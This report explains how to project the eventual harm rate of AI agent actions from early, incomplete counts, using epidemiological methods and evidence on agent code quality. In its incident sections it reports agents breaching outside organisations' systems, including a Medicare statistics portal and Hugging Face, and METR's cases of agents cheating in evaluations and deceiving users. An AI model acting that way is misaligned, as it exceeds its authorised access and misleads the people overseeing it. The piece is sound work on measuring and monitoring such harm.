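# Projecting the eventual harm rate of AI agent actions from short follow-up

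## Why an early count of harms is too low

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out actions in other software, such as editing files, changing settings, sending messages and placing orders. The *eventual harm rate*, written p, is the share of an agent's executed actions that people will ever find to have caused harm. Those who run or oversee the agent want to know p soon after launch. Dividing the harms found so far by the actions executed so far gives an estimate that is too low, often several times too low, because people discover many harms only weeks or months after the action. Epidemiologists, advertisers and insurers faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, and much of their arithmetic applies here.

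Take one action. On 1 March a company asks its agent to let a contractor read a single folder in cloud storage. The agent changes the permissions on the parent folder instead and opens it to anyone with the link. Nothing breaks and nobody complains. On 9 June an auditor notices that strangers have been downloading customer records. Execution was on 1 March and discovery on 9 June, so the *discovery delay* is 100 days. (The downloads may have begun in April. The delay runs to the discovery all the same, since no count can include the harm before then.)

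Suppose an analyst sets a *data cut-off* of 31 March, which excludes any harm discovered later. An action executed on 1 March then has an *age* of 30 days, the time from its execution to the cut-off. If nobody has discovered a harm from it by then, the agent's full log still includes the action, with no harm recorded. This record is *right-censored*, because somebody may still discover a harm after the cut-off. The company's incident register omits the action, because it lists only actions with a discovered harm. This is *right truncation*, and it leaves the data set without the long delays between execution and discovery.

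Censoring and truncation are easy to confuse. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) warns that discarding censored records in effect truncates the data. It cites an early 2020 estimate of the mean incubation period of COVID-19, which was 3.49 days without an adjustment for truncation and 4.69 days with one. The unadjusted estimate would have suggested that a 10-day quarantine catches 99 percent of cases, while the adjusted estimate suggested that it takes 14 days.

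Keeping the censored records doesn't help if the analyst treats "no harm found" as "harmless". *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) describes this mistake in advertising, where a purchase may come days after a click. If the purchase hasn't happened when collection of the training data ends, the click counts as a negative. Some of the negatives are therefore false, and most of the false ones come from the newest clicks.

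### The arithmetic of an early count

Write F(t) for the *delay distribution*: among actions whose harm somebody eventually discovers, the share discovered within time t of execution. An action of age a has probability p of belonging to that group, and, if it does, probability F(a) that the discovery has already come. The chance that it shows up as a harm by the cut-off is the product, p × F(a). Adding over all actions gives the identity on which every projection rests:

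**expected harms found by the cut-off = p × Σ F(age of each action)**

Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, derived the same relation for deaths in an epidemic. Dividing both sides by the number of actions shows that the crude rate equals, on average, p times the mean value of F over the actions' ages. Nishiura and colleagues call that mean the factor of underestimation; "visible share" is a plainer name. The visible share stays below 1 until every action is old enough for F to have levelled off.

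Rearranging the identity gives an estimate of p, which is the number of harms found divided by Σ F. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2025) do this for a single day's reports. If 4 cases have arrived and past delays suggest that 40 percent of a day's cases arrive this early, the expected final total is 4/0.40 = 10. The size of the correction varies widely between reporting systems. In *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022) found that about 5 percent of the eventual dengue cases in Puerto Rico were on record within a week of diagnosis, so the early count would need to be multiplied by about 20. For influenza-like illness in the United States, the first count already included about 70 to 90 percent of the eventual total.

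The identity holds only if p and F are the same for old and new actions. A new version of the agent can change p, and a new monitoring tool can change F.

A constructed example gives a feel for the sizes; nobody appears to have published real records of this kind for agent actions. An agent executes 100,000 actions, and people eventually find 1,000 of them harmful, so p is 1 percent. (Medical statisticians would call the other 99 percent the cure fraction.) The 1,000 delays follow a Weibull distribution, a standard family for waiting times, with shape 0.7 and scale 120 days. Half of the discoveries come within 71 days, but the slow ones pull the mean delay up to 152 days. If the analyst follows every action to the same age, the constructed counts are these:

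| Age reached by every action | Harms found | Share of the eventual 1,000 | Harm rate by that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 161 | 16% | 0.16% |
| 30 days | 315 | 32% | 0.32% |
| 60 days | 460 | 46% | 0.46% |
| 90 days | 559 | 56% | 0.56% |

The last column is a *harm rate by a horizon*, the share of actions found harmful within a stated time after execution. This rate is useful as long as readers don't mistake it for p. In the constructed example, the count would reach 887 by one year, and 113 harms would still not have been found.

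In this example, truncation also makes the projected total far too low. An analyst who has records of only the 559 harms found by age 90 would compute a mean delay of about 31 days, a fifth of the true mean. An exponential delay curve with that mean gives an F(90) of about 95 percent, so the analyst would project a total of about 590 harms instead of 1,000.

### A launch window

Real counts usually miss a larger share of harms than the table shows, because the actions in them have not all reached the same age. Suppose the agent in the constructed example executes its 100,000 actions at an even pace over the first 30 days after launch, and its operator counts the harms on day 30. The actions' ages are then spread evenly from 0 to 30 days, so the visible share is the average of F over that range, which is 0.196. (Reading F at the average age of 15 days gives 0.208, which is slightly too high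 because the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.) The operator sees about 196 harms and reports a rate of 0.20 percent, although the eventual rate is 1 percent.

If the agent stops there and the operator later recounts the harms from the same 100,000 actions, the count is about 393 on day 60 and about 512 on day 90. The reported rate rises from 0.20 to 0.39 to 0.51 percent even though the agent took no further actions, and anyone watching the rate would think the situation was getting worse.

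If the agent keeps acting at the same pace for three months and the operator compares the months on day 90, the agent will falsely appear to be improving rapidly. The observed harm rate is 0.51 percent for actions from the first month, 0.39 percent for the second and 0.20 percent for the third, because later actions have had less time for their harms to come to light. Johnson and colleagues describe the same false decline in disease surveillance, where most health agencies either publish recent counts uncorrected or leave the latest weeks off the chart. Leaving out the latest period removes the false decline but also discards the newest data, which may be all the data there is for a newly launched agent.

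Dividing the count of 196 by 0.196 gives an estimate of 1,000 harms. Random variation in the count, about 14 (its square root), changes that estimate by only about 70. The larger uncertainty is in the 0.196, which comes from the delay curve, because an operator on day 30 has seen no delay longer than 30 days. The early data determine only the product p × F(t) for short delays, and a low p with quick discoveries can yield the same product as a high p with slow ones.

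### Growth in use

Few successful agents take the same number of actions every month. If an agent takes 100,000 actions in the first month, 200,000 in the second and 400,000 in the third, more than half of its actions are under 30 days old on day 90. With the constructed delays, 30 percent of the eventual harms are visible by that day, compared with 37 percent if the agent had taken the same number of actions each month.

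For steady exponential growth there is an exact formula. Let use grow at rate r per day, and let it have done so long enough for the launch date not to matter. For every action executed today there were e^(−ra) actions executed a days ago, so the ages have density r·e^(−ra). Let the delays be exponential with mean m, which makes F(a) = 1 − e^(−a/m). The visible share is the average of F over the ages:

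**∫ r·e^(−ra) · (1 − e^(−a/m)) da = 1 − r/(r + 1/m) = 1/(1 + rm)**

where the integral runs over all ages from zero upwards. Nishiura and colleagues give the same result for an epidemic in its growth phase. If use doubles every 30 days, r is ln 2/30, or 0.0231 per day. With a mean delay of 120 days, rm is 2.77 and the visible share is 1/3.77, about 27 percent. An eventual harm rate of 1 percent then appears as 0.27 percent. A mean of 120 days is not an extravagant assumption: among the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents that Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, analysed, the mean reporting delay was 170 days.

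The formula does not depend on calendar time. While growth continues at the same pace, the reported rate stays at 0.27 percent because new actions offset the aging of old ones. An operator could easily mistake this constant rate for a settled estimate. When growth slows, the actions get older on average and the reported rate rises towards 1 percent, even though the agent has not changed.

The mean delay does not fix the shortfall by itself. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, offer a rule of thumb in which each death report follows its case report by a fixed interval. With an interval of three weeks and a doubling time of two, the epidemic doubles one and a half times in between, and the crude ratio is too low by a factor of 2^1.5, about 2.8. Exponential delays with the same three-week mean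 give a factor of only 2.0, because some of the delays are very short and beat the cut-off. The difference widens quickly as delays lengthen relative to growth:

| Mean delay ÷ doubling time of use | Visible share, exponential delays | Visible share, every delay equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% |
| 1 | 59% | 50% |
| 2 | 42% | 25% |
| 4 | 27% | 6% |
| 8 | 15% | 0.4% |

The constructed example has even more short delays than an exponential distribution. With 30-day doubling, about 33 percent of its harms are visible, even though its mean delay is longer, at 152 days. An operator who knows the growth rate and the mean delay, but not the shape of the delay distribution, can therefore still be wrong by a wide margin.

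### The SARS fatality estimates of 2003

The 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a documented case of the same error, with patients in place of actions and deaths in place of discovered harms. *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2005) re-examines it using the complete Hong Kong data. In the first few weeks of the global outbreak, dividing deaths by reported cases gave a fatality rate of 3 to 5 percent. By the end of the Hong Kong epidemic, 302 of its 1,755 patients had died (17.2 percent). Patients who died had spent an average of 23 days in hospital. In the first week of April, when the Hong Kong epidemic was already past its peak, 86 percent of the outcomes in the paper's sample were still unknown.

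Delay does not explain all of that gap, because the early figures were worldwide and Hong Kong's fatality rate was higher than the world's. Ghani and colleagues give worldwide totals of 774 deaths among 8,098 cases, or 9.6 percent. Even compared with that rate, the early estimates were too low by a factor of roughly two to three, a serious error in a number that governments were using to decide how hard to respond.

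The estimates also climbed over time. *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward* (CIDRAP News, 2003) reports that officials first put the rate below 4 percent and later at 6 to 7 percent. On 7 May, when the crude ratio was 7.2 percent (495 deaths among 6,903 cases), the World Health Organization raised its estimate to between 14 and 15 percent, using better methods and data from a few affected places. That estimate looks too high for the world as a whole, where the final ratio was 9.6 percent. A correction for delay becomes less accurate the more the patients it is based on differ from the patients it is meant to describe. Ghani and colleagues report that the rising crude figures led some people to conclude that the virus was evolving to be more lethal. The rise was an artefact of the method, and the same artefact raises the constructed agent's rate from 0.20 to 0.51 percent while the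 agent is idle.

Nishiura and colleagues later tested their correction on the Hong Kong epidemic. Using only data recorded by 27 March 2003, and assuming exponentially distributed delays from onset to death with a mean of 35.9 days, they estimated a fatality rate of 18.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.5 to 28.1). The actual rate was 17.2 percent. Estimates from earlier data were too high. This is good evidence that the correction works when the delay distribution is right. Nishiura and colleagues took theirs from previously published work, which the operator of a new kind of agent does not have.

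Agent data also have no equivalent of a SARS patient's recovery. Doctors could count a patient who left hospital as recovered, so they could divide deaths by the number of patients who had either died or recovered. Ghani and colleagues found that this simple ratio did reasonably well at most dates. No comparable event shows that an agent's action will never cause harm, so harms are the only outcomes that ever become known, and dividing harms by known outcomes always gives 100 percent.

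A count of zero also needs correcting for short follow-up. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had 42 confirmed cases and no deaths by 21 April. If all 42 patients had been followed long enough for any death to occur, the 95 percent upper bound on fatality would have been about 7 percent. Nishiura and colleagues allowed for cases too recent to have ended in death and got an upper bound of 21.2 percent. Their method multiplies the number of cases by the visible share to get an effective sample size. By the same method, 1,000 agent actions spread over a 30-day launch window, with the constructed delays and no harm found, count as about 196 fully followed actions. The upper bound on p is then 1.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if all 1,000 actions are treated as fully followed.

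### Harm that nobody ever discovers

The shortfall described so far comes from harms that people discover late. Longer follow-up removes it, and a good projection estimates it in advance. But some harms are never discovered. The auditor in the opening example, for instance, might never have looked at that folder, and the log would then have listed the action as harmless however long the follow-up. Such actions are not counted in p, which is the share of actions that people will *ever find* to have caused harm. The true share of harmful actions is p divided by the fraction of harms that people eventually discover, and the discovery dates carry no information about that fraction. For example, if the constructed agent had caused another 500 harms that no one ever noticed, every count in the tables above would be the same.

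Epidemiologists also separate the two problems. Lipsitch and colleagues treat delayed reporting and the selective detection of severe cases as different biases, and Nishiura and colleagues state that their correction deals only with delay. In an epidemic, the detection problem usually raises the fatality estimate because mild cases are missing from the denominator. It lowers the estimated harm rate for agents, since a complete log supplies the denominator but undetected harms are missing from the numerator. An operator who corrects perfectly for delay can therefore still report too low a rate.

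California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report collisions, so Abraham and colleagues could compare a press-based incident database, which relies on voluntary reporting, with a fuller record. They used each source separately to sort the same months into phases of rising, stable or falling risk. Agreement between the two was close to chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Delay is only one of several reasons for such a mismatch, but it is the only one that waiting longer removes. According to Lipsitch and colleagues, every proposed correction for selective detection needs data from outside the surveillance records. For an agent, those data would most naturally come from closely inspecting a random sample of its actions, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

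## How long harms from agent actions have taken to surface

An operator needs to know how long harms take to surface in order to correct an early count of them, but a newly launched agent has no history from which to estimate this. Nobody appears to have published discovery delays for a complete log of agent actions. The closest substitutes are news accounts of a few incidents, studies of what happened to agents' code after software projects accepted it, and estimates of how long software vulnerabilities stay hidden. The delays in these sources range from about a week to several years.

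### Four incidents from 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing got into the computer systems of outside organisations. Press reports and official documents give these dates:

| Incident | Agent acted | Developer found out | Developer told the victim | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | late September |
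| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 18–20 July | about 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | from April | by 30 July | — | 30 July |
| Three companies (Google) | May | by September | — | September |

The Medicare dates come from TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) and from the timeline of government emails in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agent was researching medical spending and retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, rated the impact as low but took the portal offline.

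OpenAI noticed the breach 54 days after it happened and took another 30 days to email the agency. The public heard about two weeks later. Only the 54 days are a discovery delay. An analyst who had nothing but the press coverage of 24 September would record 98 days, almost twice as long. (Even the 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from an American date to an Australian one. On either country's clock alone, the interval is 83 days.)

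Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, noticed the attack on it before OpenAI did. It published a post about the attack on 16 July, at most five days after the intrusion began. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs on 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke on about 20 July. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. If the dates are right, Hugging Face knew of the harm several days before OpenAI could have marked the responsible actions as harmful in its log. A projection from an operator's log has to use the later date, because the log shows no harm until then.

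For the other two incidents, the dates give only upper limits on the delay. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports Anthropic's 30 July disclosure and traces the evaluations back to April, so Anthropic took at most about four months to discover the first breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions both this case and Google's, without dates. The May date for Google's incident comes from a secondary account, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. Google confirmed the incident in September, so the upper limit is about five months.

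The Medicare delay was 54 days largely because of when OpenAI looked. Its security team found the breach in a retrospective review that, according to Information Age, covered billions of evaluation and training runs. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company discovered the breach after the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had carried out the same review at the start of July, the delay would have been about two weeks. Discoveries of this kind come in batches when somebody searches the logs, so a smooth curve fitted to the delays reflects the timing of the searches as much as any property of the harms.

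Early reports can also overstate the number of harms. Initial reports suggested that the agent had breached four Australian government websites. According to TechSpot, acting prime minister Richard Marles then clarified that the agent had only accessed public information in the normal way on three of them, so a count taken on the first day could have been four times too high.

Reporting rules do little to speed up discovery. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the event, and the reports go to authorities rather than the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Tom's Hardware reports that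 OpenAI's own framework for publishing such cases puts those that affect a third party on a "Slow Track". Outsiders may therefore wait a long time to learn even about harms that the developer has already found.

### What incident lists leave out

Using the average of the four delays as a forecast would bias it towards short delays, because the table is right-truncated, like the company's incident register in the first section. In a list compiled on 30 September, an action from 18 June can appear only if its delay was 104 days or less, and an action from 1 September only if its delay was 29 days or less. Collecting more incidents of the same kind would make the average more precise but would not remove this bias.

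The table also has no denominator, so its four known incidents could have come from a thousand actions or a trillion. The billions of runs in OpenAI's review don't provide one, because a run can contain many actions and the review is still going on. Publicity also affects which incidents are known, since an intrusion into a government website makes the news, while a wrong figure that an agent enters in its own company's accounts usually doesn't.

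Larger collections have the same limits. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. They searched 17 types of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record includes a supporting quotation and labels for what happened, how it became public and whether a real party suffered a consequence. A generative AI system took the action itself in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24 percent) involved actual harm.

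That 24 percent mostly reflects which kinds of disclosure the registry contains, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as a harm rate. Across the full registry, 179 of the 202 records of real-world attacks and safety failures involved actual harm, compared with only 5 of the 285 records of responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. Leaving out one prolific website raises the figure from 24 to 31 percent. One record may also represent a campaign with many victims, so even a perfect registry of this type would not provide a count of harmful actions.

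To compute a discovery delay, an analyst needs both the date of the action and the date of the discovery. The dates that Kumar and colleagues discuss are disclosure dates, which vary in precision, and their records for 2026 stop at 5 September. Anyone who wanted delays would have to go back to the linked sources and piece the dates together. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, the editors sometimes do that work in free text. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1228* is one example: the editor's notes reconstruct how a contractor uploaded applicants' personal data to ChatGPT over a few days in March 2025. (A person made that upload, so the case isn't an agent action at all.)

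METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR grades each case by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived, but the page gives no dates. Eighteen cases come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting examples from a much larger number of cheating attempts. The other 26 come from public documents and from companies that shared them anonymously.

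The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of the 44 listed cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them. The delay in discovering such cases could be as short as the time it takes somebody to read the log. But a list of known incidents contains few that monitoring would miss, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

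### Agents' code after it is merged

Open-source software has a public, dated record of what agents contributed and what happened to it afterwards, which the incident lists lack. Researchers can follow every line that agents added in a given period, including the lines that never caused trouble, as a *cohort*.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked what happened to lines of code after they were added to 182 repositories, where software projects keep their code and its history. They collected the changes that projects merged (accepted into the main code) between 1 May 2025 and 31 May 2026, and used names and signatures in the change records to identify which came from agents. For each added line, they recorded whether a later change had altered or deleted it, when, and for what purpose. They classified the purpose using keyword rules, and used a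 language model for unclear cases. On a sample of 100 changes, the labels agreed closely with a human reader's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94).

Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of the lines written by agents and 2.7 percent of those written by humans. These figures resemble harm rates by a 180-day horizon, with a bug fix treated as the discovery of a harm. Xia and Miller calculated them with a method that treats the possible outcomes for a line as competing, because once someone rewrites a line to add a feature, a bug fix can no longer change the original.

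In both groups, fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks after merging. The agents' curve rose above the human curve early, and the two then ran roughly parallel. If harms surface the way bug fixes do, the *discovery hazard*, the rate at which people discover still-hidden harms at a given age, is highest at the start and then declines. This is encouraging for anyone with only a short follow-up, but it doesn't show how many harms remain hidden after the curve flattens. The study covered 13 months, so no line of code had longer follow-up than that, and the agents' lines were younger on average than the human ones.

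At the end of the window, 75.8 percent of agent lines were still unchanged, against 65.6 percent of human lines. Some of that difference could arise because the agent lines were younger and had less time to change, just as the newest month of actions looks safest in a crude count. Xia and Miller therefore also compared the rates of change at equal ages within the same repository. The *hazard ratio*, the rate for agent lines divided by the rate for human lines, was 1.11 for changes of any kind (95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), which is compatible with no difference. For bug fixes alone, the ratio was 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16).

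The gap was smaller when automatic scanners checked each change for known types of security weakness as the code went in, a method that involves no waiting. Per line of source code, agent contributions had 1.14 times as many findings as human ones, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe type. Scanners detect only what their rules describe, but their results do not depend on how long anyone has followed the code. An operator can use this kind of check to see whether early harm counts differ because of quality or only because some harms are discovered sooner.

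### A survival study with a different result

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about agents. They followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests (proposed bundles of changes) in 215 repositories until the end of 2025, which gave each line at least five months of follow-up. They counted any modification to a line as an event, whatever its purpose.

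| | Xia and Miller | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| End of follow-up | 31 May 2026 | 31 December 2025 |
| Any later change, hazard ratio of agent to human lines | 1.11 (0.85–1.45) | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) with equal weight per pull request; 0.91 (0.69–1.20) with equal weight per line |
| Corrective changes | 49% higher rate for agent lines | 35.6% of the commits that modified agent lines, 32.5% for human lines |

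The two studies disagree less than they appear to about changes of any kind. Neither found that projects rewrite agents' code significantly sooner than human code, and the finding that agents' lines last longer depends on giving each pull request the same weight. The studies do disagree about corrections. Xia and Miller found a relative correction rate of 1.49. For Rahman and colleagues, the rate can be estimated by multiplying their hazard ratio of 0.83 by the ratio of agents' share of corrective commits (recorded sets of changes) to the slightly lower human share. The result is about 0.9, or about 1.0 if every line has equal weight. This estimate is rough because the shares are based on commits and the hazard ratios on lines, but no reasonable refinement would raise it from 0.9 to 1.5.

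The choice of agents may explain part of the gap. The pull requests in *Will It Survive?* date from before August 2025, and nearly all the agent ones came from GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Devin. The estimates for Cursor and Claude Code were in the opposite direction (1.81 and 1.66), but with only 44 and 31 pull requests they are too uncertain to interpret. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* is better evidence on corrections, because its labels agreed with a human reader's. Rahman and colleagues did not check their labels by hand, and they caution that their corrective shares are not defect rates. They also cite a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues that measured fixes per pull request, which is closer than a line of code to what an operator would call one action. In that study, 3.68 percent of agent pull requests and 2.34 percent of human ones had a follow-up fix within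 30 days.

*Will It Survive?* also shows how short follow-up can mislead. In the first 14 days after merging, agent and human lines changed at nearly the same rate, with a hazard ratio of 1.01. The ratio was 0.85 from day 14 to day 90 and 0.65 after day 90, so a study that stopped after two weeks would have missed the difference. Rahman and colleagues note that the agents' later follow-up covered a different calendar period, which may explain some of the change.

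They also asked whether agents' code lasts only because its defects take longer to appear. If so, bug fixes should make up a noticeably larger share of the changes to it. The difference was small (35.6 against 32.5 percent), and they saw no sign of late-surfacing defects during their follow-up period. The test is weak because it compares the purposes of the changes without checking whether the bug fixes came later, and the follow-up was too short to catch most defects that take more than a few months to surface.

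How soon someone returns to a change seems to depend on where it was made. Among the agent-edited files that somebody later modified, 15 percent were next modified within a day and 33 percent only after more than a month. The best predictor of that timing, though a weak one, was how often people had changed the file in the previous three months. Agents' errors may likewise surface sooner in frequently changed files than in files that nobody opens. If an operator's early harm reports all concern heavily used systems, they are a poor basis for estimating delays elsewhere.

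### Why a bug fix is only a proxy for harm

The 4.0 percent is higher than a harm rate would be, for two reasons. Most bugs harm nobody, but a fix to a line that misaligned a button counts the same as a fix to one that exposed customer records. A bug fix can also change lines that were never faulty, because the repair needed them to work differently.

Other effects work in the opposite direction. A developer may repair a serious fault by editing a different file, changing a setting or switching the feature off, and the study then records no bug fix for the faulty line. If someone deletes the line in a routine clean-up before noticing the fault, the study never records it, even if the line has already done damage.

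The record also gives the date when the project merged the fix, not when somebody noticed the problem, so the interval includes diagnosis and repair. This may add an hour for a trivial bug and several weeks for a difficult one. Code that reaches the main branch has also often passed human review, unlike many agent actions. Xia and Miller found that agent code needed roughly 6 percent more maintenance, relative to human code, for each additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. An agent that sends messages or changes permissions without anyone checking resembles the projects that reviewed the smallest share of their changes.

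These weaknesses affect the 4.0 percent figure more than the pattern of when harms were discovered. An operator shouldn't take that figure as a forecast of harm for an agent that does something other than write code. The tendency for harms to be discovered early is more likely to apply to other agents, provided their users notice mistakes during ordinary work, as programmers do.

### Vulnerabilities that stay hidden for years

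People don't notice a security vulnerability during ordinary work, because the software runs normally until somebody looks for the flaw or exploits it. The same is true of the wrongly shared folder from the first section. For such actions, the history of software vulnerabilities is a better comparison than the history of bug fixes, and its delays are much longer.

*Securing the World's Software* (GitHub, 2020) reported that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks, just over four years. GitHub warned that this figure was biased upwards, and the figure describes open-source software from before agents wrote any of it. Using a different method, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) also estimated an average lifetime of about four years. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser,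 to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution.

With delays like these, an early count misses most of the eventual harms. If the delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of 218 weeks, people discover 5.7 percent of the eventual total within 90 days and 21 percent within a year. In the constructed example, the 90-day share was 56 percent. To estimate the eventual total of vulnerability-like harms, a 90-day count would have to be multiplied by about 17. Across the range of delays from Chromium to OpenSSL, that factor varies from about 9 to about 29.

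Vulnerability records are also right-truncated, and in a young project every recorded lifetime is short because the code has not existed for long. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that as projects matured, the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed each year rose. Agents began contributing to open-source projects in large numbers only in about May 2025, when Xia and Miller's window starts, so no vulnerability those agents introduced can yet have a recorded lifetime of four years.

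AI tools that search for vulnerabilities could shorten the delays, and the Medicare incident shows that an agent can find a flaw in a live system without being asked to. At first, though, the recorded lifetimes of flaws would rise. If a new tool searches an old project and finds flaws that have been there for one, five and ten years, the average lifetime of the flaws found that year goes up, even though discovery has become faster. The improvement shows only later, in code written after the tool came into use. An operator who starts reviewing old logs will likewise see a batch of long delays from past actions, followed by much shorter delays for new ones. Delays recorded before the reviews began would then overstate how long future discoveries will take.

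## Preparing the records

An operator can measure the delay between its own agent's actions and the discovery of their harms, instead of borrowing delays measured elsewhere. This requires the agent's action log and the reports of harms people found. To combine them, the operator has to decide which actions count, what counts as harm, which date counts as the discovery, when the data end, and how to match a harm to an action. It is best to write these rules down before counting anything, because each can change the projected rate.

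The result is a table with one row per action. This constructed example has a data cut-off of 30 June 2026:

| Action | Executed | Harm discovered | Age at cut-off | Status at cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Opens a folder to anyone with the link | 1 March | 9 June | 121 days | Harmful, delay 100 days |
| B. Emails an invoice to the wrong customer | 20 May | 22 May | 41 days | Harmful, delay 2 days |
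| C. Changes a backup schedule | 10 April | None | 81 days | Censored |
| D. Updates a price list | 2 June | None (complaint of 24 June still open) | 28 days | Censored |
| E. Deletes old customer records | 25 June | None (discovered on 4 July) | 5 days | Censored |

Only actions A and B have delays to record. The other three had no confirmed harm at ages of 81, 28 and 5 days. The ages of A and B are also measured to the cut-off, because the sum Σ F in the projection covers every action, harmful or not.

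### Which actions count

An action counts as *exposed* once the agent has executed it in a system where it could do harm. This excludes proposals that a person rejected, trial runs on copies of the data, and commands that failed without changing anything. If the agent tries four times to send a message and succeeds on the fourth, that is one exposed action. Actions that only read data also count, since the agent in the Medicare incident caused a breach just by retrieving data.

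The operator should count large batches of automatic output separately from other actions. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-examined the 854,139 lines of merged code that they had followed in *Will It Survive?*. About a quarter of the lines were third-party code or files that tools generate, and nearly all of these came from human contributors. When a project regenerates such a file, every line in it counts as modified. With these lines included, later changes had affected 46.5 percent of human lines but only 20 to 22 percent of agent lines, so agents' code appeared to last far longer. Without them, the human figure fell to 25.0 percent and most of the gap disappeared. An agent that rewrites thousands of cache entries every night can distort a harm rate in the same way.

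### What counts as harm

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that official definitions of an AI incident differ a good deal. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database also includes events that nearly caused harm. The European Union's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, covers some events that cause no harm, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

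An operator can adopt any of these definitions, but the choice affects the count. Suppose the auditor had found folder A open before any stranger downloaded from it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) follows the OECD in calling such an event a hazard rather than an incident, so under that rule action A would not count as harmful. Each harm also needs a severity grade, because serious and slight harms may take different lengths of time to surface, and a growing number of trivial reports can raise a combined rate even if serious harm is no more common.

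An operator with thousands of reports will want software to sort them. Rahman and colleagues compared software with 618 human labels on a similar task, deciding why a developer had changed a piece of code. Keyword rules agreed poorly with the human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38). Three language models agreed with the human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.69 to 0.71, against 0.68). A label chosen by all three models matched the human one 86 percent of the time, but this fell to 54 percent when only two models agreed, so a person should read the cases where the models split.

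The labeling method can change the result. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the hazard ratio for bug fixes to agents' code was 0.68 with keyword-first labels and 1.37 with language-model labels. Neither differed significantly from 1. This makes the higher correction rate that Xia and Miller reported less certain, although Xia and Miller's rules matched a human reader far better than Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules did.

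### Which date counts as discovery

The operator could date a discovery from the first signal (such as a complaint), from the confirmation that the action caused harm, from the notice to the victim, or from publication in the press. In the Medicare incident, using the press date almost doubled the measured delay.

For a projection, it is safest to measure the delay from the action to the confirmation of harm. An action enters the count only once somebody has confirmed the harm, so its delay must end on that date too. If the delay ends at the first signal instead, the projection will be too low. Suppose that the 559 harms by day 90 in the constructed example were first signals, and that confirming each one took another 20 days. By day 90 the operator would have confirmed only the 496 harms signalled by day 70. On the first-signal curve, 56 percent of eventual harms have appeared by day 90.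 Dividing 496 by 56 percent yields about 890 eventual harms instead of 1,000.

The date of the first signal should still have its own column, because it shows how much of each delay was spent investigating. Sidhu and colleagues propose a report form with a start date, a detection date and an end date, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. Their detection date is the date of the first signal, so a projection also needs a confirmation date. The European Commission's form has fields for the same three dates but doesn't formally define them, so one company could take "end date" to mean the day of the repair and another the day the harm stopped.

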